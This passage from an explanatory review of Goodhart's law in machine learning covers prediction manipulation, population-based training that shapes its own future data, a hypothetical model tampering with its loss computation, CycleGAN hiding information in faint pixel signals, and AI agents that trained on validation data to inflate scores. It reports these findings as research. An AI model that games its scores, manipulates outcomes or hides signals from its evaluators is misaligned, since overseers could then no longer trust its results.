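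Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The experiment deliberately let the training gradient run through the effect of each prediction on the decision. Without competition, models became better at predicting the results of whichever action was taken, but their accuracy across all actions rose early and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With competition, both kept improving. A second experiment started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the effect on the decision from the gradient reduced the manipulation. This change amounts to training on historical data, so the result supports the view that ordinary label-matching doesn't reward influence. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model reduced manipulation faster and further.

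As another remedy, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring forecasts by an unbiased estimate of the divergence alone, which removes the benefit of lower entropy. For a yes-or-no event, $(p - y_1)(p - y_2)$ would be such an estimate if one could observe two independent outcomes, $y_1$ and $y_2$, after the same report. On average it equals $(p - q)^2$, which is 0 for the report of 0.5 above and 0.0144 for the report of 0.8. However, many events happen only once, so a second outcome is often hard to obtain.

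Dai's hidden answers are another way to remove the influence, but a commenter on Dai's post described a case where some could remain. Suppose several firms run oracles on the stock market, and each hides its answers at different random times. While one firm's forecast is hidden, the others may publish theirs, which can move the prices that become the first firm's labels. If the oracles make similar predictions, each could learn from outcomes that the others influenced.

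### Selection around a supervised learner

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether supervised learners take advantage of their influence on future data. It uses a prediction problem with no inputs and two targets. Both targets average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But whenever the guess for the second target exceeds 0.5, the first target has no variance on the next round. Guessing just above 0.5 therefore adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first target's variance from the error on the next round.

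Training with plain stochastic gradient descent almost never produced this behavior. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning settings. It runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. When replacements were frequent, learners in large populations often ended up guessing above 0.5. The loss function and the rules for the labels did not change.

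Each learner was still matching its labels, but the outer procedure used only the learners' scores and kept the best scorers. The exploitation therefore came from this outer procedure, which learns from scored outputs by trial and selection, rather than from the label learning inside it. It happened even when the outer procedure replaced learners after every step, which left no time to compare long-run results. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that a learner now guessing above 0.5 probably did so a moment ago as well, so it already has the easier target when the comparison takes place.

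Rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment reduced the effect to nearly the level of plain training, because a learner that makes the future easier then mostly benefits whichever learner arrives next. But the fix did not work well in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, where showing people articles on a topic increased their interest in it, and users drifted away if the articles bored them. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster than ordinary training did, and also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. The simulation had these shifts built in, so it can't show how large they would be on a real site. But it suggests looking for them wherever a company repeatedly keeps whichever recommender best predicts live users' clicks, since the company is then running a similar outer loop by hand.

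In a thought experiment from the discussion of Dai's post, such a loop arises from a simple algorithm that leaves a model alone when it succeeds at its current task and completely scrambles its parameters when it fails. Nothing in the algorithm refers to future tasks, but only models that keep succeeding last long, so a model that makes its own future tasks easier has an advantage. The commenter who proposed this later agreed that the argument doesn't carry over to gradient descent, which moves away from parameters that raise the current loss.

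### A model that pursues low loss

Alex Turner had a more basic objection to Dai's original claim. A physical computer calculates the loss, so the loss is not truly independent of what the oracle does. Dai replied that the risk still seemed much smaller than in reinforcement learning, or in supervised learning where people write the labels after seeing the answers. The discussion that followed raised a problem that no labels can fix. One model might try to bring its answers close to the labels, while another tries to lower the number the grading program records. They behave identically in training as long as neither has a chance to tamper with the program, so training can't favour the first on the basis of their answers.

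Dai's revised view is that computing a supervised loss is usually simpler than computing a reward, and so harder to hack, but that people perhaps shouldn't depend on this for safety. Supervised learning also doesn't explore, so unlike reinforcement learning, it can't stumble onto a way to corrupt its loss. A supervised model would hack its loss only if it had come to pursue low loss, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, whereas in reinforcement learning the training algorithm could find the hack even if the model pursued no goal.

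This is more defensible than the original claim, but "doesn't explore" needs qualifying, because gradient descent can still follow a faulty loss downhill, as it did with the probabilities that didn't add up to one. It also shifts the question from the training signal to the kind of model that training produces. Dai argued that gradient descent should keep pushing a model away from accepting a higher loss now for later gains. Another commenter replied that models that care about the future might be simpler or easier to find, so they could arise even though training doesn't reward them for caring about it.

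There is little evidence on either side. Krueger and colleagues' plain learners did not use an opportunity to lower their future loss, but each had only two adjustable numbers, far too few to represent a goal. The reward-seeking experiments on OpenAI's o3 don't settle the question, because those models had gone through reinforcement learning. There seems to be no published case of a model trained only on fixed labels tampering with its own loss. Such a case would be hard to recognize in commercial language models, because most have also had reinforcement learning by the time outsiders can test them.

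## Can self-supervised objectives be satisfied without learning what was wanted?

Developers train a network on a pretext task, such as recognizing a photograph's rotation, only so that it learns useful features. Features are numbers the network computes from an image, which another program can use to find objects or identify species. But the loss measures only the answers to the pretext task, so a network can give correct answers without learning any useful features, even if every training label is correct.

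### Patches and coloured fringes

In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) trained a network on pairs of square patches cut from the same photograph. The second patch came from one of the eight positions around the first, and the network had to work out which. A network that recognizes a cat's ear and a cat's mouth can tell that the ear belongs above the mouth, so the researchers expected the task to teach it about objects. They used 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, without its labels.

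"Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction" describes a network trained to predict where one image patch lies relative to another. The researchers foresaw two ways the network could do this without recognizing anything. A texture might continue from one patch into the next, so they left a gap of about half a patch between patches. A long line could still cross the gap, so they also shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels.

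A third shortcut, which surprised the researchers, came from camera lenses. Lenses bend different colours of light by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras the green part of the image ends up slightly smaller than the red and blue parts. This leaves thin green and magenta fringes that vary with position in the frame. A network that detects the fringes can locate each patch in the frame, and two locations are enough to work out the patches' relative position. The researchers noticed the problem when they looked up which patches the network treated as similar and found that some matches came from the same place in other photographs, whatever they showed.

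To confirm this, they trained a separate network to predict the coordinates of a single patch. On the tenth of images where it did best, its root-mean-square error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best tenth lowers any predictor's error, so a fairer comparison is with the best tenth after the colour cue was removed, where the error was 0.321.

They removed it by subtracting the part of each pixel's colour that lies between green and magenta. With $c$ for the red, green and blue values and $a = (-1, 2, -1)$,

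$$c' = c - \frac{a \cdot c}{a \cdot a}\,a$$

One fix turned pure green, $(0, 1, 0)$, into the grey $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, and pure magenta, $(1, 0, 1)$, into the lighter grey $(\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac23)$. Another replaced two of the three colour channels, chosen at random, with noise. After further training on labelled images, the networks scored 45.7 and 46.3 out of 100 at detecting objects, while the same design without the pretext task scored 39.8. The researchers did not report a score with the colour fringes left in, so it's unclear how much the fixes contributed.

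Both fixes also discard colour that a later task, such as telling bird species apart, might need. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen (2017), in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning*, blurred the colours but left the brightness sharp, which smears the fringes and keeps broad areas of colour. Average accuracy at identifying bird species and car models rose by 1.45 points over a baseline that dropped colour channels. They gained another 1.5 points by turning some images upside down and training the network to detect this too. Fringes that normally indicate the upper left corner indicate the lower right in an upside-down image, so a network relying on them alone would be wrong half the time. Training on upside-down objects may also have helped in other ways. Mundhenk and colleagues doubted that random shifts achieve much, since this kind of network can match lines at any offset. They also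 thought some line-matching might help a network learn simple features.

These fixes depended on somebody spotting each cue. Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, trained a second network to find the cues. This network, which they call a lens (it has nothing to do with cameras), makes small changes to each image $x$ that make the pretext task harder. In its basic form it minimizes

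$$-L_{\text{pretext}} + \lambda\,\lVert x - \text{lens}(x)\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the loss discourages large changes. To test the idea, the researchers added a small arrow to each image in a rotation task, which gave the rotation away. They then trained a simple classifier on the features to sort images into ten classes. Its accuracy was 81.8% without the arrows, 17.8% with them, and 76.8% when the lens network processed the images. With ordinary ImageNet photographs, the lens network improved accuracy by between 1.8 and 3.7 points on four pretext tasks.

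In the rotation task, the lens network hid watermarks, whose text shows which way is up. It also altered dogs' eyes and noses, which a later task might well need. Even watermarks are useful if the later task is to detect them. Minderer and colleagues therefore define a shortcut only by how easy it makes the pretext task, and they give the final classifier features from both the altered and the original images.

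Many newer methods train a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies, or "views", of the same photograph. Designers alter the copies heavily to keep the network from relying on cues such as colour. When Minderer's group applied the lens network to one of these methods, SimCLR, the lens network learned to make some of the same alterations that SimCLR's designers had chosen by hand.

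### When the network supplies its own target

In the patch task, a network that always gives the eight positions equal probability has a loss of $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. Doersch's network got stuck at this loss until the researchers changed how it normalized its internal values, but the high loss made the failure obvious.

Comparing two views of an image removes this protection, because the target for one view is now the network's own output for the other. An encoder turns each view into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss is the distance between the two embeddings. The encoder can make this distance zero by outputting the same embedding for every image, a failure called representation collapse. The embeddings then can't be used to tell a cat from a truck.

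*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) shows that a model can minimize a self-supervised loss without learning useful features. The lowest possible loss was −1. Without a safeguard, training quickly reached −1, but the outputs became constant, and a classifier using them was right 0.1% of the time, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. With the safeguard, the loss stayed higher and accuracy was 67.7%.

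An ordinary classifier can't collapse in this way because its labels are fixed. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) replaced the fixed labels with label embeddings that the network also learned, so that training could move the labels towards the images as well as the images towards the labels. On handwritten digits and small photographs, accuracy on the training images rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling. In the paper's simplified model, collapse occurs only if some examples can't be classified consistently. If these are a small fraction of the data, the network first learns to classify and then slowly collapses.

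Designers prevent collapse in three main ways. *Contrast terms* push the embeddings of different images apart. If the network has to pick the matching view out of 256 candidates, a constant output makes them all equally likely, which gives a high loss of $\ln 256 \approx 5.55$. The drawback is that the method needs many other images for comparison. Lee and Lee (2025), in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, note that such methods perform poorly with fewer, and Chen and He say that SimCLR needs batches of around 4,096 images to work well.

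Chen and He used stopped gradients as a safeguard. The training procedure treats one view's embedding as a constant when it computes the update. A small extra network, the predictor, is trained to predict that embedding from the other view's. Stopping the gradient doesn't change the formula for the loss, so it isn't obvious why it should help.

A toy version with one-number embeddings shows how it can. Let the encoder multiply its input by $w$ and the predictor multiply the result by $p$. Suppose each view $x_1$ and $x_2$ has an average square of 1, and their product averages 0.8. The loss is then

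$$L = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p\,w\,x_1 - w\,x_2)^2\big] = \tfrac12\,w^2\,(p^2 - 1.6\,p + 1)$$

The bracket is positive for every $p$, so ordinary gradient descent always shrinks $w$ towards zero, and the encoder collapses. If the procedure treats $w x_2$ as a constant, the update to $w$ is instead proportional to

$$w\,p\,(0.8 - p)$$

With $p = 0.5$ this is $+0.15w$, so $w$ grows and the encoder moves away from collapse, even though the stated loss goes up. With $p = 1$, which is equivalent to having no predictor, $w$ shrinks. In Chen and He's experiments, accuracy likewise fell to 0.1% when they removed the predictor but kept the stopped gradient.

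*Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimizing the stated loss always leads to collapse when the encoder and predictor are linear. It also proves that training with stopped gradients does not, in general, minimize that loss or any other smooth function. The same is true of a popular variant that takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. In the toy version, $w$ stays the same when the predictor is the best possible one, $p = 0.8$. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader version of this result for networks that predict their own next embedding. If the predictor is always optimal and the gradient is stopped, embedding components that start out different cannot become identical.

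*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes early training in terms of two opposing effects, a driving force $\gamma$ and a decay $\sigma$. In the toy version these are $0.8p$ and $p^2$. The encoder escapes collapse along any direction where $\gamma/\sigma$ exceeds 1, and tests on more than 800 configurations of a model for tabular data confirmed this boundary. The theory applies near the collapsed state, so it explains how training escapes collapse better than it explains what the network learns afterwards.

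Stopped gradients don't guarantee success. In 10,000 simulations with one-number inputs, Ponce and colleagues found that training collapsed 18% of the time with stopped gradients and 7% of the time with the slowly updated copy. On real videos, neither method stabilized within 300,000 steps, and accuracy with stopped gradients eventually declined.

*Variance terms* penalize embeddings that are not spread out, so a constant output no longer minimizes the total loss. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) compares the earlier safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and replaces them with a single term, which projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. A constant output has no spread in any direction, so its penalty is high. *Equilibrium World Models* (2026) uses the same term in a system that predicts its own next embedding,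 without stopped gradients or a second encoder.

The new term still allows partial collapse. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, used gradient descent to search for batches that passed the bell-curve test while occupying only part of the space. With 256 embeddings of 64 numbers each, the test accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Larger batches helped, but testing more directions didn't. Their replacement test, which checks the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them, rejected all the batches the original wrongly accepted. Training with it also matched the accuracy of earlier methods on ImageNet in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. But Das and Chaudhari argue that embeddings shouldn't fill the space evenly, because training works better when ambiguous images can have shorter embeddings.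 Leaving some dimensions unused is therefore not necessarily bad.

Embeddings can be well spread and still lack the information designers need. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) points out that most safeguards track overall statistics such as variance, so they may miss the loss of specific information about how actions change the world. A more drastic solution is to take targets from a frozen encoder, as in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026). Fixed targets can't collapse, but this approach requires a good encoder to already exist.

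### Hidden signals in maps

CycleGAN is a system for translating images from one style to another without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network, $F$, turns photographs into maps, and another, $G$, turns maps into photographs. Training combines two losses. The first comes from additional networks, called discriminators, that learn to distinguish generated images from real ones, and it is low when the generated images look real. The second requires each image to survive a round trip:

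$$\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert + \lVert F(G(y)) - y \rVert$$

where $x$ is a photograph and $y$ a map. The hope was that $F$ would have to preserve the photograph's content in the visible features of the map, for example by drawing a building where the photograph shows one.

The round trip reproduced details that seemed to be missing from the generated map. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed the roof as solid grey, yet the dots reappeared in the reconstructed photograph. $F$ had encoded the details in faint variations between neighbouring pixels, which became visible when the researchers increased the contrast.

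They then added random noise to the maps. Noise with a standard deviation of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could. Compressing the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction. Disturbances that varied little from one pixel to the next had far less effect. So $G$ was getting most of its information from the faint signal rather than from the visible map.

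Training also made the receiving network, $G$, more sensitive to hidden signals while $F$ learned to produce them. Chu and colleagues used gradient descent to find changes to arbitrary maps that would make $G$ output a photograph of their choice. Changes too small to see were enough, and the required changes became smaller as training went on.

$F$ hides information because many photographs correspond to the same map. Maps leave out details such as roof colours and the positions of trees. $G$ can produce only one photograph from a plain map, and it will be wrong for most of the photographs that share that map. The round-trip loss can reach zero only if the map carries extra information. Chu and colleagues suggest giving maps an additional channel for this information so that $F$ doesn't need to hide it in the picture.

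*Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) tried to block the signal in a CycleGAN that turned outlines of cell nuclei into realistic microscope images, which were meant to train a program that finds nuclei. In one bad case, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the system reconstructed almost the whole original set of outlines from it. A missing nucleus hardly makes a microscope image less realistic, so the discriminator did little to prevent such omissions. The researchers filtered out the finest half of the detail before the system converted the images back to outlines. The share of the program's detections that were correct then rose from 74.3% to 94.0%, and its F1 score, which also counts missed nuclei, rose from 68.6% to 74.0%. A denoising network worked about as well, while adding random noise gave erratic results. On a simpler set of images, the filter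 improved the F1 score by only 2 points.

### How close these cases come to exploitation

The four questions for telling a wrong target from an exploited score give different answers here:

| | Lens fringes | Collapse | CycleGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a perfect learner fail? | Possibly | Possibly | Yes |
| Would more data from the same source help? | No | No | No |
| Tried, scored and kept? | No | No | Not by trial and error |
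| Can the output change the score without matching a label? | No | Yes, by moving the target | Yes, the map has no label |

A model can reach a low pretext loss with either useful or useless features. Recognizing objects helps a model work out where image patches belong, but so does detecting the color fringes left by the lens. If the objective is only to minimize the distance between the embeddings of two views of an image, an encoder that gives every image the same embedding reaches zero, just like one that gives each image its own embedding, identical for both views. With CycleGAN, the useful solution scores worse, because the dots on a roof in an aerial photo can't be reconstructed from a plain map.

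More photographs from the same cameras would contain the same fringes. Doersch's network was also slightly more accurate on new ImageNet photographs (40.3%) than on its training photographs (39.5%), so memorization was not the problem.

The cases come closer to exploitation as the model gains influence over how training scores its output. A patch's position is fixed before the network sees the patch, so the network can match the label but not change it. The color-fringe case is therefore a problem with the target, which rewards predicting positions when the designers want knowledge of objects. In a collapsing encoder, the target is another of the model's own outputs, so training can lower the loss by changing the target. In CycleGAN, the original photograph is a fixed target for the reconstruction, but the generated map has no label. The map's score depends on a discriminator and on $G$,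 which training adjusts to make better use of whatever information $F$ hides in the map.

One could object that these cases are not exploitation, because nobody tried different outputs and kept the ones that scored well. Gradient descent computed each parameter change from the loss. The objection holds if exploitation requires trial and selection. The difference also matters in practice, because a gradient passing through $G$ can build up a hidden signal across thousands of pixels that random trial would almost never produce. Limiting the number of attempts, which helps against best-of-$n$ sampling, would not help here.

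But the objection is weaker for CycleGAN than for the other two. $F$ does produce maps during training, other networks score them, and training strengthens the hidden signal because the score does not penalise it. That fits the broader definition of exploitation, in which training reinforces a behaviour because an error in the score favours it. Collapse is harder to classify, since the loss correctly measures the distance between embeddings but the target can move.

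The bell-curve test that guards against collapse can fail to detect missing dimensions. Das and Chaudhari compared the 48-dimensional batches they had found by gradient descent with 1,000 batches drawn from a true 64-dimensional bell curve. The 48-dimensional batches scored as closer to a bell curve than any of the real ones.

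## Does overfitting belong to either category?

Gao and colleagues count overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training sample, as a special case of Goodhart's law. The proxy is the model's score on a finite set of examples, but the designers want the model to do well on other examples too.

There is a good case that overfitting exploits the training signal. A model that stores every training label and answers "no" to everything else has zero training loss, so it beats a sensible model on the training set, but it does worse on new cases. Skalse and colleagues count a reward as hackable if this kind of reversal can occur.

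Many cases also resemble extremal Goodhart, in which a score tracks quality only up to a point. Early in training, most changes that lower the training loss also lower the population loss. Once the model has learned the general patterns, it lowers the training loss further by fitting quirks of individual examples. Accuracy on new cases can then fall steeply, as it did for the network that memorized wrong labels for handwritten digits. Overfitting can therefore serve as the model for a stronger version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure hard enough worsens performance on the real goal rather than just failing to improve it.

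### The best of 1,000 guessers

Suppose 1,000 classifiers answer yes-or-no questions by guessing, and a developer keeps the one with the highest test score. With $k$ classifiers and $n$ questions, the winner's average score is about

$$\frac12 + \frac{m_k}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

where $1/(2\sqrt n)$ is the standard deviation of one guesser's score and $m_k$ is the average of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. For 1,000 draws $m_k$ is about 3.24. On 100 questions the standard deviation is 5 points, so the winner scores about 66%. On 10,000 questions it is half a point, and the winner scores about 51.6%.

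Each of these classifiers has a true accuracy of 50%. A developer who picked one before seeing the scores would expect it to get 50% on the test, and the winner will get 50% on new questions. The labels are correct and the questions are fair, so the extra 16 points come entirely from picking the classifier that scored highest by chance.

Selection still helps when the classifiers differ in skill. If their true accuracies vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 1,000 classifiers on a 100-question test scores about 73%, and its true accuracy averages about 61%. The gap between the two is an example of regressional Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law caused by noise.

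### Where the comparison breaks down

Overfitting is not target misspecification, because it can happen even when the target is correct. A perfect learner with unlimited data would have no accidental patterns to fit. More data from the same source also shrinks the gap, as it did when the number of questions rose from 100 to 10,000, but it would not have fixed the hospital's cost label or stopped the boat from circling.

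More comparisons also make a reward model harder to exploit, so asking whether more data would help doesn't cleanly separate overfitting from exploitation. Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons was substantially better. So a model can exploit the sampling error in another model it is trained against.

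The lack of an adversary doesn't exclude overfitting from Goodhart's law, because the law's regressional and extremal forms don't require one. Other standard examples of the law do involve people who manipulate a measure, like the writers who added a citation to everything, so the law is broader than overfitting.

### Tuning against a test set

Developers change a model, check its score on the test set, and keep the change if the score went up. This is learning from scored outputs, with the developer acting as part of the optimizer, whereas a network learns from its labels directly.

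*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives theoretical limits on the error in test scores. If developers choose $k$ models without looking at the test results, the error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\ln k / n}$. If they use earlier scores to build later models, the error can reach the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$.

A simple attack shows the difference. An attacker submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 two-choice questions, then reverses every set that scores below 50%. The sets now average about 50.4% correct, and a majority vote among them is right on about 60% of the questions. Picking the single best set would have given only 51.6%. On new questions the vote is no better than guessing, because the scores revealed only part of this test's hidden answer key.

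Ordinary practice seems to do much less damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covered more than one hundred machine learning contests on the platform Kaggle. It compared the public rankings, which contestants could see throughout, with final rankings on separate data, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect directly by training 36,000 models. For each of 40 pairings of a network design with a dataset, they ran 30 searches, each over 30 random choices of settings such as the learning rate. Choosing settings on the test set instead of a separate validation set raised the reported accuracy in all 40 pairings. The increase was 1.3 to 2.8 points on the smallest dataset, which had 2,767 examples, and less than 0.2 points on the largest, which had 60,000.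 In 35 pairings, the increase was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the same design came first on every dataset under both methods. However, random search doesn't use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so it is closer to picking the best guesser than to the majority vote.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt suggested that benchmarks survive heavy reuse because researchers respond mainly to clear improvements on the best result so far, so most scores have little influence on what they do next. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because many more submissions can be the best at something. They attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting random rules for sending each question to one of two models, then combining the rules by majority vote. When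 the benchmark released only new records in the overall score, the attacker came first on the test but not on held-out questions in 49% of trials. When it released task-by-task results for every submission that no earlier one dominated, this happened in 95% of trials. The attacks were deliberate, so these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in normal development.

AI agents now do some of this tuning. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop models for eight datasets. When the agents saw only validation scores, their results on validation and held-out data stayed close. The agents did just as well when they learned only whether each model beat the previous best. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of these yes-or-no answers, each leading to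 one model. But the selection effect depends on the logarithm of that number, so with 5,000 validation examples, the winner's true accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its validation score, with 95% confidence.

The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance no matter what. For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels, which increased the advantage of memorizing the examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

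Scores alone can also mislead agents that modify themselves. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested several methods for deciding which changes to keep by reusing one benchmark. With some of these methods, agents accepted changes that were not real improvements, even with a 10,000-item benchmark.

### Exact fits that do little harm

A perfect training score often isn't a bad sign, though one might expect it to be if overfitting were simply Goodhart's law. Suppose a weather station records the temperature every hour, with an error of up to a degree. One curve follows the true temperature but jumps to the recorded value for a thousandth of a second around each reading. It fits every error exactly and is still right almost all the time. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are readings also fits the errors exactly, but it may swing wildly between readings.

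A model with barely enough parameters to fit its data can do so in only one way, but a much larger network can do so in many, and training may find one that works well on new cases. The training score then overstates how well the model does on new cases, but optimizing that score hasn't made the model much worse. The stronger version of Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency that depends on the model and how it is trained.

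In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens and varied weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. At the usual weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse on new text than one with 600 million. When they used about 30 times as much weight decay for the larger models, the loss fell steadily as models grew.

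Averaging the outputs of several networks reduced the loss further. The networks that worked best in large groups had made more passes over the data with less weight decay, which suggests that each was individually more overfit. Averaging partly cancels errors that differ between networks, but it would not cancel the error from a wrong target, because every network would learn it.

### Repeating the training text

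Computing power is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers increasingly train language models for several passes, called epochs, over the same data. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 million to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 epochs and compared each run with a run on the same amount of fresh text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. Tokens in later epochs were worth less, and about a quarter of the repeated runs with a suitable comparison did worse than a single pass over the same text.

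The extra loss from repetition, in bits per byte of new text, closely followed

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\,z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)\,N}{U}$$

where $R$ is the number of epochs, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of different tokens. A model with 300 million parameters that makes four passes over a billion tokens has $z = 0.9$ and an extra loss of about 0.018. With four billion different tokens and the same number of passes, the extra loss is about 0.004. Larger models overfit sooner on a fixed body of text: in a separate set of runs, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

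Changes to training can reduce the harm from repetition without changing the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that ten times the usual weight decay cut the penalty for repetition by about 70%. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a method based on random masking helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

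Uneven repetition is harder to classify. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 90% of the training tokens from documents used once and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. A model with 344 million parameters did worst when the pool was repeated about 100 times, matching only a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power. A larger pool repeated a few times, or a tiny pool repeated thousands of times, generally did less damage. A simple linear regression with duplicated examples also did worst at an intermediate number of repetitions, so the effect isn't limited to language models.

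Some of this damage is overfitting, but repeating only some documents also gives them extra weight. A learner that matched the resulting mixture perfectly would assign those documents far too much probability. To that extent, the training target is wrong, and a larger corpus with the same pattern of repeats would not correct it.

### Is overfitting active exploitation?

Overfitting counts as exploitation if "exploitation" means only that training reinforces whatever an error in the score favours. The training loss gives too much credit for memorizing accidental patterns in the training data, and gradient descent reinforces that memorization. But this broad definition also covers the hospital model, which needed a new label, whereas an overfit model needs more data or more weight decay.

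If exploitation requires trial and selection, a network that fits fixed labels isn't exploiting its training signal, so ordinary overfitting belongs to neither category. Repeated tuning against a test set does count as exploitation, whether a person, a search program or an AI agent does it. This reading is the most useful of the three because it points to remedies: limiting how often anyone can consult the test set, limiting what each result reveals, or checking the selected model on fresh data.

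If the model itself has to aim at the score, neither an overfit classifier nor the best of 1,000 guessers qualifies. Bertran and colleagues' agents did pursue a score, because they were told to maximize validation performance, but the models those agents trained on the validation examples only fitted the labels they were given.

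## Does shortcut learning belong to either category?

Unlike an overfit model, a model that relies on a shortcut does well on new examples from the same source as its training data and fails only when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts using successively harder tests of decision rules. Many rules fit the training examples, fewer also work on held-out examples from the same distribution, and fewer still work on data that differ systematically, such as photographs of cows on beaches when the training photographs showed cows on grass. A shortcut is a rule that works on the held-out examples but not on the systematically different data.

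This definition leaves open why a model learns a shortcut, and there are three possible causes. The shortcut may improve the best achievable prediction on the training distribution. It may fit the training data exactly as well as the intended rule, or the intended rule may fit better but be harder to learn.

### When the shortcut improves the prediction

Suppose a model is trained to distinguish cows from camels using equal numbers of photographs of each. The animal's shape, as well as the model can detect it, gives the right answer 90% of the time. The background, grass or sand, does so 95% of the time. Within each class, the two cues' errors are independent.

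The cues conflict in $0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 14\%$ of photographs. In those cases the odds that the background is right are

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.9} \approx 2.1$$

which is a probability of 68%. The best predictor therefore follows the background whenever the cues conflict, and its accuracy is 95%. If people then use the model on photographs whose backgrounds carry no information about the animal, its accuracy falls to 50%, while a rule that uses only shape still gets 90%. The log loss changes in the same way:

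| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with uninformative backgrounds | Log loss in training | Log loss with uninformative backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Best use of both cues | 95% | 50% | 0.119 | 0.790 |

The best predictor from training does worse than always answering "50%", which would give a loss of 0.693. If the designers care about photographs with uninformative backgrounds, the added loss from training on the wrong target, $\Delta$, is $0.790 - 0.325 = 0.465$. This is target misspecification, because a perfect learner would still fail even though every label is correct. It resembles the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma, whose records were accurate but came from the wrong situation.

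In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a medical case using 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions. Geirhos and colleagues write that the model had learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. This is statistically sound on the training distribution, because a faint shadow is more likely to be pneumonia at a hospital where more patients have it, but it doesn't help at a hospital the model has never seen.

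Language data contain similar clues. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true given the first, might be true, or contradicts it. To build the datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to write one new sentence of each type. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier that saw only the workers' sentences. It chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would be right for 34% of SNLI.

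The workers often contradicted a sentence by adding a negation, and wrote a sentence that might be true by adding a purpose or a reason. For sentences that had to be true, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors", which both appeared in the example in SNLI's instructions. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of those may also be hard for other reasons, but a gap this large suggests that the models relied heavily on the clues.

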